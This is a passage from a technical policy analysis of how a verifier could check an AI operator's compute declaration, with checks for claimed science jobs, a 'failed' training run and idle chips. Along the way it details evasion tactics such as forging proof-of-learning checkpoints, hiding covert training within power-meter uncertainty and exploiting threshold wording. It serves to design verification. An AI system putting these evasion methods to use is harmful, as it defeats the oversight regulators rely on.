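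In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can track the real effects perfectly. They want one that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they largely ignore work that needs little compute. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some work because companies could then use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information.

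Counting too much compute can discourage safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting rules to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety training uses up the same allowance as capability training, a company under commercial pressure will probably cut the safety training. A regulator's plans should also depend on whether safety work advances capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules tested, committing compute before the safety technology is known loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

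The strict line seems right for large jobs. An operator that wants to exempt 100,000 chip-hours of safety training can write a page explaining why and publish the results. For small jobs, an exemption is hardly worth arguing over or documenting.

The invented operator's declared run and failed run use 22% of the cluster's chip-hours, or 35% if its experiments are counted with them. Both figures are over a 15% cap, so the operator could not comply just by calling all its experiments safety research.

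### Simulations and number formats

The operator's 5 million chip-hours of scientific computing are equivalent to about 2,300 chips running nonstop for 90 days. A project that large should be easy to document. Public supercomputer centers award time to named projects after expert review, so each project has a proposal, a decision and an account with a fixed allowance. A private operator may have only a contract, but if the scientists work at an independent university, they have their own copy of it and should be able to describe what they did.

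Scientists may not publish their results until a year or more after the computation, but the verifier can look at the program and its output in the meantime. Many simulations use well-known programs, such as GROMACS for molecules, and inspectors can measure how fast one runs on the operator's chips. If each chip simulates 200 nanoseconds of a protein's motion per day, 5 million chip-hours should have produced about 42 milliseconds of simulated motion. If the scientists have only 4 milliseconds, the verifier should ask what the chips did for the other 90% of the time. It could also rerun a random stretch of the simulation.

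Another test is the number format the chips use. Many simulations use double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI developers mostly train in 16 or 8 bits. According to Nvidia's data sheets, an H100 does at most 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Training a language model in double precision would therefore be impractically slow. If the invented chips slowed down by the same factor, taking the declared model past the threshold would require over 800 million additional chip-hours instead of 55.5 million.

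A chip whose double-precision units are busy most of the time is almost certainly not doing large-scale AI training. Nvidia's monitoring software can report how busy these units are, but on the operator's own cluster the verifier would need some way to trust the report.

A lack of double precision is weak evidence against the operator's claim, because plenty of real science uses less precise numbers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts switched its main forecasts to 32 bits in 2021, and GROMACS normally does most of its calculations in 32 bits.

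The type of chip can also be a clue. Nvidia has given up much of the double-precision speed in its newer AI chips. The B200 does about 40 trillion double-precision operations per second, and the B300 little more than 1 trillion. It would be very odd for an operator to buy thousands of B300s for double-precision simulations. Not all new AI chips have this weakness, since AMD's MI355X still does about 79 trillion.

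Emulation weakens this argument. In the Ozaki scheme, software splits each double-precision number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast units built for AI, and adds up the results. With eight pieces per number, it needs about 36 short multiplications for each full one. A B200 can do roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would give up to 125 trillion emulated double-precision operations per second, about three times its speed without emulation. Nvidia added emulation to its standard mathematics library in 2025.

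A chip with slow double-precision units can therefore still do precise science, at least where most of the work is multiplying matrices. Emulation helps much less with the many simulations that spend their time on other things. With emulation, a real simulation can also keep the 8-bit units busy, as AI training does. Busy double-precision units are still good evidence for the operator's claim, but idle ones are now even weaker evidence against it.

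Sensors might still recognize the pattern of the work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulations of bodies that attract each other. But they also tested training jobs that imitated a common scientific calculation, the fast Fourier transform, and Seferis and Fist expect evaders to imitate weather and physics simulations. The program and its output are harder to fake than the pattern, because a fake simulation produces no results that an independent scientist could use.

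### When the science is itself training

Scientists increasingly train AI models to predict the weather, the shapes of proteins or the effects of changes in DNA. An operator can truthfully call this scientific computing, but the chips are also training a model. Sensors would detect the training and the published results would be real, so the verifier has to ask whether the rule covers this kind of model.

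For weather models the answer is often no. The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a model that can only forecast the weather. Weather models have also been small. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on 32 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. Ignoring differences between the chips, the invented operator would have to train more than 200 models of that size to use 5 million chip-hours.

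Biology is more serious, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design pathogens. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general one. At 40% utilization, the invented cluster would reach it after 69,400 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the science entry. All 5 million chip-hours would yield 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 72 times the threshold. For comparison, the protein model ESM3, released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Under a rule like this, the science entry could conceal the clearest violation in the operator's account, even though it is the smallest working entry.

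An operator could exploit the word "primarily" by mixing just enough ordinary text into the training data to make biological sequences a minority, and then arguing that only the general threshold applied. A limit on the amount of biological data would be harder to avoid than a limit on its share.

A single project can also combine simulation and training. Researchers may simulate millions of molecules, train a model on the results, and then use the model in place of the slow simulation. For such a project, the operator should separately report the hours spent on simulation, on training and on running the model. If it has put them all under "scientific computing", an auditor should be able to separate them using the job scripts.

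An operator might also start from a general language model and train it further on chemistry papers. This is ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the subject, and the verifier should add its compute to the original model's training total. The saved parameters would show which model the operator started from.

### What confirming the two entries would achieve

Together, the experiments and the scientific computing account for 19 million chip-hours, too few to take a model past 10^26 FLOP even if added to the declared run. Confirming these uses is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer hours in which a developer could hide a larger run.

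To rule out a separate undeclared model, the verifier has to confirm more than 24.7 million chip-hours of the operator's account. If it confirmed both entries in full, it would need another 5.7 million, which could come from the 15 million chip-hours of customer inference if bills and speed tests supported them. To rule out continued training of the declared model, it would need 19.6 million beyond the two entries, which is 4.6 million more than all the customer inference.

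To count an experiment's hours as explained, though, the verifier has to know both that the experiment took place and what happened to its parameters. If the parameters later went into the declared model, the experiment's compute would still count toward that model's total.

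## The claim that a training run failed

The hypothetical operator attributes 10 million chip-hours to a failed training run. That is equivalent to running the whole cluster for about 8.3 days, or 42% of the 23.9 million chip-hours its two large runs used in total. The word "failed" could describe at least four different events.

| What happened | What the operator usually does | What should remain |
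|---|---|---|
| A fault in the hardware or software interrupted the run | Restarts from the latest checkpoint | Error logs, fault tickets, replaced parts |
| The run diverged: its loss (prediction error) rose and stayed high | Goes back to an earlier checkpoint and often changes a setting | A loss curve showing the rise, alerts to staff, abandoned attempts to continue |
| The run worked, but the model was disappointing | Looks for the cause and starts again | Test scores, messages about the cause, a changed configuration in the next run |
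| The operator chose to stop | Keeps the checkpoint and may resume | A dated decision and a working model |

### Stopping with a usable checkpoint

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused a large reinforcement learning run while it tightened security, and restarted it on August 28. If OpenAI had filed a declaration the day before, it could truthfully have listed the run as stopped. An operator could similarly declare that a run had failed, then resume it after the verifier accepted the explanation.

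A run like this still counts under a rule about capability, because a usable checkpoint has whatever capability the compute produced, regardless of why the operator stopped. At 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, the failed run alone would exceed the EU's threshold.

The model from a "failed" run may be unfinished, but finishing it later can take relatively little compute. Developers normally make smaller and smaller changes to the parameters toward the end of training, and a model that misses this stage is worse. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a flagship model whose developers skipped this stage during pre-training. They then averaged four late checkpoints and trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens, equal to 13% of the 15.1 trillion in pre-training. At that ratio, the invented operator could finish its "failed" model with about 1.3 million more chip-hours.

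A more serious objection is that counting these runs discourages operators from stopping when they see something dangerous. This would be a good argument against a penalty, but a duty to report that the checkpoint exists puts very little burden on a cautious operator.

Disappointing models can be usable too. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a subtle bug in the code that split SmolLM3, a small language model, across several chips. The model was performing below expectations after 1 trillion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), and the team started again. The abandoned model was still a language model, though worse than it should have been. Even a diverged run leaves its earlier checkpoints. So whichever event the operator claims, the verifier should ask for the best surviving checkpoint and test it.

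### How often faults interrupt training

In most large runs all the chips work in step, so a single broken chip can stop thousands of others. Developers track the effect with a measure called effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. The figures below come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026).

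| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 unexpected ones in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | Not given for this run | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, or one every 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, larger scale | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new recovery method |

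The new method in the last row restarts only the group of chips that contains the fault, while the other groups keep training.

Failure rates don't scale consistently with the number of chips. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the size of the job. But *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000, which is a much smaller drop than proportional, while Meta's drop between 32,000 and 100,000 chips is much larger than proportional. Rates also differ between small clusters of similar size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expects a failure every four to eight hours on 512 chips, whereas *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 20 restarts in 55 days on a cluster of 504, or about one every 66 hours. A verifier should therefore ask for the maintenance history of the specific cluster.

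An operator might also cite much worse precedents. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that failures wasted 56% of the total time when Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips. But that model is from 2022, and the more recent runs in the table lost far less, except at 100,000 chips.

### How much work a fault destroys

After a fault, the run loses whatever it did since its last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. It also loses the time needed to restart. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save can hold up training. As an approximation:

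lost share = s/c + (c/2 + r)/f

Here s is the time to save a checkpoint, c the interval between checkpoints, r the recovery time and f the time between failures. The lost share is smallest when c = √(2sf), which engineers call Young's formula.

The invented cluster has 6,250 servers. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, it would have about 14 interruptions a day, or one every 100 minutes. Wan and colleagues measured a pause of about 13 seconds (0.22 minutes) for a standard method of saving a model with 256 billion parameters. For recovery, this example uses the 10 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues report at 100,000 chips, which is probably too long for a cluster half that size.

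c = √(2 × 0.22 × 100) ≈ 6.6 minutes

lost share = 0.22/6.6 + (3.3 + 10)/100 ≈ 17%

That comes to about 4 million chip-hours over both large runs, well short of 10 million. A verifier could check this against the fault tickets. Each interruption would waste about 11,000 chip-hours, so losing 10 million would take around 900 interruptions. At the published rate, about 290 would be expected in the 20 days that the two runs would occupy the whole cluster.

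The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If the cluster failed half as often as Meta's 100,000 chips, it would have an interruption every 36 minutes and lose 39% of its chip-hours, or 9.3 million. That loss is nearly the whole entry, so the rates alone can't settle the question.

The timing of the losses is stronger evidence. A broken chip sets a run back by a few minutes. Such losses are spread across every run on the cluster, so the declared run's 13.9 million chip-hours would already include a share of them. A broken chip would not make an operator throw away eight days of work, and neither would a damaged checkpoint if the one before it is sound. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was unreadable, so the developers resumed from step 2,909 and lost a hundred steps. To explain a separate run of 10 million chip-hours, the operator has to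 show that the run diverged or had a design fault.

### Divergence and design faults

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. For comparison, the loss of K2-Horizon's flagship was around 0.9 late in the first phase of training. A short spike does not count, because most runs recover from those without intervention.

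Developers can usually rescue a run that doesn't recover on its own. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM team saw about 20 loss spikes, and each time went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. For OPT, Meta lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters.

*K2-Horizon* describes an unusually troubled training run for its flagship model. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times in 450,000 steps, in addition to routine restarts from the latest one. At one point they resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going further back, which solved the problem. Yet the deepest rollback discarded only 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the run. Even if every rollback had been as deep as the deepest one in its phase, the discarded work would have come to 36% of the final run,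 whereas the invented operator's failed run is 72% as large as its declared one.

A run is also unlikely to diverge for days without anyone noticing. K2-Horizon's monitoring software checks the loss every 30 minutes. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that when an earlier model from the same developers had a severe spike, their software restarted the job and sent a message to the team's chat. If the invented operator blames divergence, it should be able to show a long series of failed attempts to rescue the run.

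A design fault that the operator found late is more plausible, since the loss can fall smoothly while the model turns out worse than planned. But the SmolLM3 team found its bug after 1 trillion tokens of a planned 11-trillion-token run. An operator that lost far more training than that would need to explain why its tests didn't catch the problem sooner.

One training run can appear in the scheduler log as dozens of jobs, so the log can't establish whether the run failed. Wan and colleagues describe a run on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept improving the code. Across ByteDance's training jobs, deliberate changes to code or data caused 17% of recorded incidents. A long list of interrupted jobs is therefore normal for a successful run.

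Staff messages are more useful as evidence of the decision to abandon the run than of ordinary restarts. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times in Llama 3's 54 days, so routine faults may leave only automatic logs. The invented operator's failed run, by contrast, would be worth $20 million at the $2 per chip-hour that its customers pay, so several people must have discussed writing it off. Faults that are hard to diagnose also leave records. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

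If the declared run came after the failed one, its configuration should include a fix for whatever went wrong. If an operator blames a bug but starts the next run with the same code, the explanation is weak.

### Replaying parts of the run

If the operator kept its checkpoints, a verifier can repeat some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this to establish who had trained a model, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted it to checking compliance with rules on large training runs. The operator keeps a training transcript of the settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier chooses a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the same data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

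As with inference, rounding keeps the rerun's parameters from exactly matching the recorded ones. The verifier therefore measures the distance between them relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment, and accepts a small difference. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the tolerance has to be larger than the random differences between honest reruns but much smaller than the distance between separate training runs.

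A forger can try to work within that tolerance. One attack, from *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), adds slight noise to the training data so that each update moves the parameters where the forger wants them. The original method also chose segments predictably. It checked the largest changes in each pass through the data, so a forger could do real training for those segments and invent the rest.

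*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses both problems. In its scheme, a fingerprint of the dataset determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes it very hard to design data afterward to fit a chosen result. The paper also describes a test that takes little compute and works on every segment. A model that has just trained on a text predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage gradually fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage for the data that supposedly produced it, the operator probably made up the checkpoint.

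Checking 1% of the data in this way used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, which would be 130,000 chip-hours for the hypothetical operator's failed run. Rerunning suspicious segments would take additional compute.

An operator that claims a failed run has a reason to exaggerate how much it trained, whereas the usual worry is that an operator trained a model for longer than it admits. The operator could report a real failure of 1 million chip-hours as one of 10 million. The memory test is well suited to detecting this because it distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

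Choi and colleagues list the method's gaps. It misses modest amounts of undeclared data in a few segments, and combinations of known attacks might defeat it. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. Their experiments used models with at most a billion parameters. The verifier also has to see the data and parameters, or use a closed computer that both sides trust.

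Later schemes try to reduce the storage or computation that replay requires. *OVIG* (2026) lets the operator choose how many steps lie between the checkpoints it commits to. Longer gaps leave fewer checkpoints to store, but the verifier must rerun more training to check each segment. In *SciCheck* (2026), the operator sends fingerprints of its checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the operator may delete the others. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so their operators would have to send fingerprints at fixed intervals instead, perhaps every day. The fingerprints would then exist before anyone knew that the run would fail.

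Replay shows that the training took place, but not that it went badly. To check a claim of divergence, the verifier could rerun the last stretch of training and see whether the loss rises again. When K2-Horizon's developers resumed from a checkpoint just before one spike, six attempts reached the point where it had occurred, and five of them spiked again within a few steps of it. A smooth rerun is weaker evidence against the operator's claim than a repeated spike is for it, because divergence depends heavily on chance. In the study of noisy data, two of four runs diverged although they differed only in their random numbers.

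### Keeping and deleting checkpoints

Checkpoints are often missing for innocent reasons. If the failed model was as large as the declared one, each full checkpoint would be about 3 terabytes, and keeping every checkpoint from a run that saved one every 6.6 minutes for 8.3 days would take more than 5 petabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping only the last three, and K2-Horizon's developers kept roughly one in twenty. An operator that says it has no checkpoints at all from a $20 million run is harder to believe, especially if it still has some from its other runs.

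The operator might offer to delete what is left of the failed run, so that it can never contribute to a larger model. This would remove a head start of 10 million chip-hours, since the operator would need another 59.4 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP from the run's last checkpoint, compared with 69.4 million from scratch. But the operator would keep everything its researchers learned, along with any text the model had already generated, which could help to train another model.

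As with generated text, nobody can prove that every copy of the parameters is gone. They would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copies may also leave the site routinely, as K2-Horizon's did when a scheduled job uploaded finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Inspectors can ask the cloud provider for its records and watch the operator wipe every known copy, but someone may have made another.

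Deletion also destroys the best evidence that the run happened and that it failed. Before agreeing to deletion, the verifier should therefore replay its sample of the run and test the last usable checkpoint. It should also keep a way to recognize the model later, such as a random sample of one parameter in a million, or 200,000 numbers. These would reveal very little about the model and might still match a later model that the operator trained from the same checkpoint, whereas one more training step would completely change a cryptographic fingerprint. The parameter sample would catch only careless reuse, because an operator could defeat the comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which need not affect its output.

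Given these limits, the verifier is safer assuming that a usable checkpoint still exists, even after the operator reports deleting it. The entry for the failed run would then stay open, and the operator would have to report any later model trained from that checkpoint. An honest operator would have to repeat one line in each declaration.

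## The claim that the chips were idle or poorly used

The hypothetical operator reports 15.1 million chip-hours, 14% of its total, as idle. This could mean that 7,000 of its 50,000 chips did nothing for the whole 90 days, or that the whole cluster stopped for 12.6 days. Idle chips leave no output, invoices or checkpoints, so the operator has little to show a verifier. The claim is also ambiguous because people call chips unused in at least five different situations.

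| State of the chip | What reveals it | Power draw of an L40S chip |
|---|---|---|
| Not installed | Delivery records and a count in the warehouse | None |
| Installed but off | No current in the rack's power cable | None |
| On but unallocated | No job in the scheduler log, and power at its lowest level | About 35 watts |
| Allocated but waiting | Compute, memory and network counters near zero during a job | About 110 watts |
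| Busy but inefficient | Useful FLOP far below the chip's peak | Depends on the work |

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured these wattages on a university cluster, recording 756 Nvidia chips every second for 31 days. The paper counts a chip as waiting if, for at least five seconds, a program is loaded but the compute and memory counters all stay below 5% and the chip's links carry less than 1 gigabyte per second. A waiting chip usually keeps its clock running fast, probably so that it can resume work quickly. In one test, a waiting chip's power was still high after 34 minutes.

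The scheduler log records a chip as allocated even while it is waiting. In university jobs that lasted at least two hours, chips were active for only 61% of their allocated time. They waited with a program loaded for 15% of it and had no program loaded for the other 24%, for example because the job was still downloading a model. If these shares applied to the invented cluster, another 36 million idle chip-hours would be counted under training, inference and research. A company's cluster may be quite different, but the operator's 15.1 million chip-hours could be an honest count of unallocated time and still leave out most of the idle time.

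### Utilization on a dashboard and utilization of peak speed

The "GPU utilization" on a typical dashboard is the share of time the chip was running any calculation at all. An H100 contains 132 processors, and a program that keeps just one busy shows up as 100% utilization. A finer measure averages over all the processors, but it still counts a processor as active while it waits for memory.

The 40% assumed for the invented cluster is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic a model needs. MFU differs from the figure on the dashboard, which can show 100% for a chip whose MFU is 11%.

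The Information reported that Elon Musk's company xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia chips, had an MFU of 11%, based on an internal memo that a source had seen. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* confuses MFU with the share of chips in use in its title, which implies that 89% were idle. Every chip can be busy all day at an MFU of 11%. Wccftech also gives figures of 43–46% for Meta and Google, and says that xAI is aiming for 50%.

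The assumed MFU affects the estimate for the invented cluster more than the entire entry for idle chips does. Even if no chips are idle, assuming an MFU of 30% instead of 40% lowers the cluster's capacity over the 90 days by about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of the declared run.

Utilization also changes how much the verifier has to confirm. To rule out a separate undeclared model at 40% utilization, the verifier must confirm more than 24.7 million of the 94.1 million unexplained chip-hours. At 30%, such a model would need 92.6 million chip-hours, so the verifier would have to confirm only 1.5 million. At xAI's reported 11%, the cluster would take about 210 days to reach 10^26 FLOP even if it did nothing else.

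An operator with something to hide would want the verifier to believe that its software is slow. A low average speed doesn't rule out a violation, because the hidden run might be the one job that the operator had tuned well. The verifier should instead assume the highest rate that the hardware can sustain. It could measure this rate by running its own training program on servers it picks at random, since the operator could easily slow down a program that the operator supplied.

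The operator might also count the same idle time twice. If 86% of the chips run at 40% utilization and the rest are idle, the average over all the chips is 34.4%. An operator that first subtracts the idle hours and then applies 34.4% to the remaining hours removes another 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the idle chips could have done. This could easily be an honest mistake, so a declaration form should have the operator state whether the utilization figure includes idle time.

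### Unused capacity at real sites

Chips now often arrive before there is power to run them. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which cites internal emails seen by Business Insider, Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. It was storing some of them in warehouses because some of its American sites didn't have enough power. A spokesperson called this "best business practice".

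The problem goes beyond Amazon. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that through 2028 American data center developers face a shortfall of about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips that Morgan Stanley expects to be sold by then. Half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October.

A claim that chips are not installed is therefore quite believable at the moment, and inspectors can check it by counting crates. A verifier who estimates a company's capacity from its purchases will overestimate it, because some of the purchased chips are not installed. Bryant mentions that companies could also take older chips out of existing data centers to make room for newer ones. The old chips still work, so the verifier would need to know where they went.

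Evidence about unused electricity is harder to apply to chips. Cambridge Network's *Data Centres are causing idle grid capacity that is blocking Britain’s switch* describes an analysis of more than five million meter readings from 96 data centers in London and the east and southeast of England. The typical site drew 18% of the grid capacity it had booked, and the twelve largest drew 7%. The analysis comes from TwentyForty, a freight organization that wants the capacity for electric trucks. Even so, an estimate of the number of chips at a typical site based on its booked power could be five times too high. Computer Weekly offers the innocent explanation that large sites booked electricity for chips they had yet to receive.

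*Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) reports that much of Britain's data center capacity sits unused. The analysis uses a dataset that Alexander compiled for the investigative group Watershed Investigations, covering 154 sites with a combined capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts, measured as the electricity demand of the computing equipment. But 93 of the sites are under 10 megawatts and only one is over 100, so few could hold the invented cluster, which needs about 73 megawatts. Many of the sites presumably contain no AI chips. The figures show that unused capacity is common, but they can't be used to establish how much of an AI cluster is normally idle.

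Dean and Larsen's 7% comes from an invented disclosure, but their definition of idle compute is still useful. They count compute as idle if it is not turned on or not in use, including spare chips kept ready, downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. Chips that are waiting or running inefficiently don't seem to fall under this definition, so an operator that counted them as idle would need to say so.

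A company with idle working chips can also let others use them. Colossus 1, an xAI cluster with over 220,000 chips, may have had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot Grok needed. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI handed the cluster over to its rival Anthropic.

### What the site's electricity meter could show

Suppose that each of the invented chips draws 700 watts at full load and 100 watts when idle. At full load for the whole period, the chips would use 75.6 gigawatt-hours. The idle entry would reduce this by about 9:

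15.1 million chip-hours × 600 watts ≈ 9.1 gigawatt-hours

A meter could measure a difference of that size. The whole site, including servers and cooling, would use about 200 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, and good commercial meters are accurate to within half a percent, or about 1 gigawatt-hour.

It is hard to tell what caused the difference. The chips would have used the same total energy if all 50,000 had worked the whole time at an average of 616 watts, and real chips seldom draw their rated maximum. Lei and colleagues found that their cluster used only 41.6% of the energy it would have used at full rated power. Cooling can also hide the difference. The invented site draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. If that ratio fell to 1.24, perhaps because of cold weather, the site would save about as much energy as the idle chips did.

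The timing of the idleness is more informative than the total. If the whole cluster stopped for 12.6 days, the chips' power would fall by 30 megawatts, an obvious drop. If 7,000 chips were idle throughout, the reduction would be a steady 4.2 megawatts, which a verifier could easily mistake for slower work elsewhere. A verifier should ask which servers were idle and on which dates. It could then check the power running through each row's cable, where idle chips at 100 watts are easy to distinguish from working ones at 600 or 700.

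Even at the level of a row, average utilization cannot replace a power measurement. Lei and colleagues replayed requests from a real coding service on eight chips, first spreading the work evenly and then concentrating it on fewer of them. Concentrating the work cut energy use to 56% of the original level, while average utilization hardly changed, though customers would have waited longer for answers. Two operators could therefore report the same utilization but use very different amounts of energy.

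### How much computation a power reading can hide

A verifier might hope to work out how much computation took place from the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how far an operator could prevent this. It assumes that the declared work really ran and that the verifier has a meter the operator can't falsify. The operator controls everything else, including the chips' settings, the numbers they multiply and the hidden work.

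In the paper's model, a chip's power is its overhead plus the energy per operation times the number of operations per second. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation was about 13.5 times higher for 32-bit numbers than for 8-bit ones. Within one format, the values of the numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An operator could do its declared work with numbers that need little energy, let the verifier assume that they need more, and use the difference for hidden work.

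Two limits apply. The hidden work has to fit within the energy that the verifier would accept as honest, and within the time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of the chip's peak capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of these two amounts:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F)

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of peak capacity the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy each declared operation might take. r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can take. ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead power, F is the peak speed, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's.

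For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the A100 measurements gave 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit work took as little as 0.51, and the chip runs such work twice as fast. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 1.16

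(The picojoules and the trillions cancel.) The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared format. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work uses the faster format.

The bound assumes that the operator can minimize the energy used by its declared work, its overhead and its hidden work all at once, which may be impossible. In an actual test, cheating runs still hid 41% of a chip's capacity while using the same total energy as honest ones, so power is a weak check by itself. On the invented cluster, 41% of peak capacity over 90 days would be 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold.

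More information makes the bound much tighter:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Only the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Each row includes the conditions above it. At 0.059, the invented cluster could run about 2.3 × 10^25 hidden operations. Together with the declared run, that would be less than half of 10^26, so a verifier that met every condition could rule out a violation.

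Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran it, and nobody has a deployable way to observe that speed. Without it, the bound on the hidden share stays at about 1. The bound also widens if the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Rerunning the work on another manufacturer's hardware might leave a hidden share of about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

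The paper's measurements came from one model of chip and its internal energy counter. A meter outside the chip would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain. The paper gives no bound for a whole facility, where an operator could choose how to distribute the declared work among thousands of chips. Its percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the invented cluster.

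The method looks more useful for chips that the operator declares idle. With no declared work, h is zero, and only the uncertainty in the overhead remains. The formula then allows hidden work equal to 26% of capacity, but this assumes operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. For the cheaper of the two language-model workloads, which took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, it allows about 5%:

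41.2 / (2.53 × 312) ≈ 0.05

If the invented chips behaved like A100s, the 15.1 million idle chip-hours could hide about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2.2 × 10^25 if the chips had worked normally. The verifier would need separate meters for the idle chips, because on a shared meter the other 43,000 chips could mask any activity on the idle ones.

### Sealing, cooling and filling the memory

If an operator expects some chips to stay unused, inspectors can take them out of service. They could unplug the power and network cables of the 875 servers that hold 7,000 chips, put tamper-evident seals on the sockets, and point a camera at the racks. For chips in a warehouse, they could seal the crates. None of this would require access to software or reveal the operator's secrets.

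Seals can't confirm that chips were idle before they were sealed, though, and they don't suit spares that must be ready to replace broken chips within minutes. For the invented operator's 90 days, the verifier would have to rely on whatever records exist.

Cooling records can reveal computation that doesn't show up in electricity data because it runs on power from an unmetered source, such as gas turbines on the site. A verifier can calculate the chips' power from the flow of cooling water and the rise in its temperature. A row of 1,000 working chips gives off 0.7 megawatts of heat, enough to warm 17 liters of water per second by 10 degrees Celsius. If the chips are idle at 100 watts each, the same flow warms by only 1.4 degrees. The operator usually controls these sensors too, but it would have to falsify two sets of readings consistently.

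The memory test that Monfared and colleagues built could suit chips that are declared idle but stay switched on. It fills a chip's memory with random data, which makes hidden training much harder. This would be a nuisance on a working cluster, but it is harmless on a chip that the operator declares idle.

A verifier could instead keep the chips busy with its own calculations. Doing this for 15.1 million chip-hours would use an extra 9.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $1.2 million at 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American average that Lei and colleagues use. The memory test should need far less electricity. But either test would have to run often, because an operator could pause a hidden job during an occasional test.

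### Why an operator might leave chips idle

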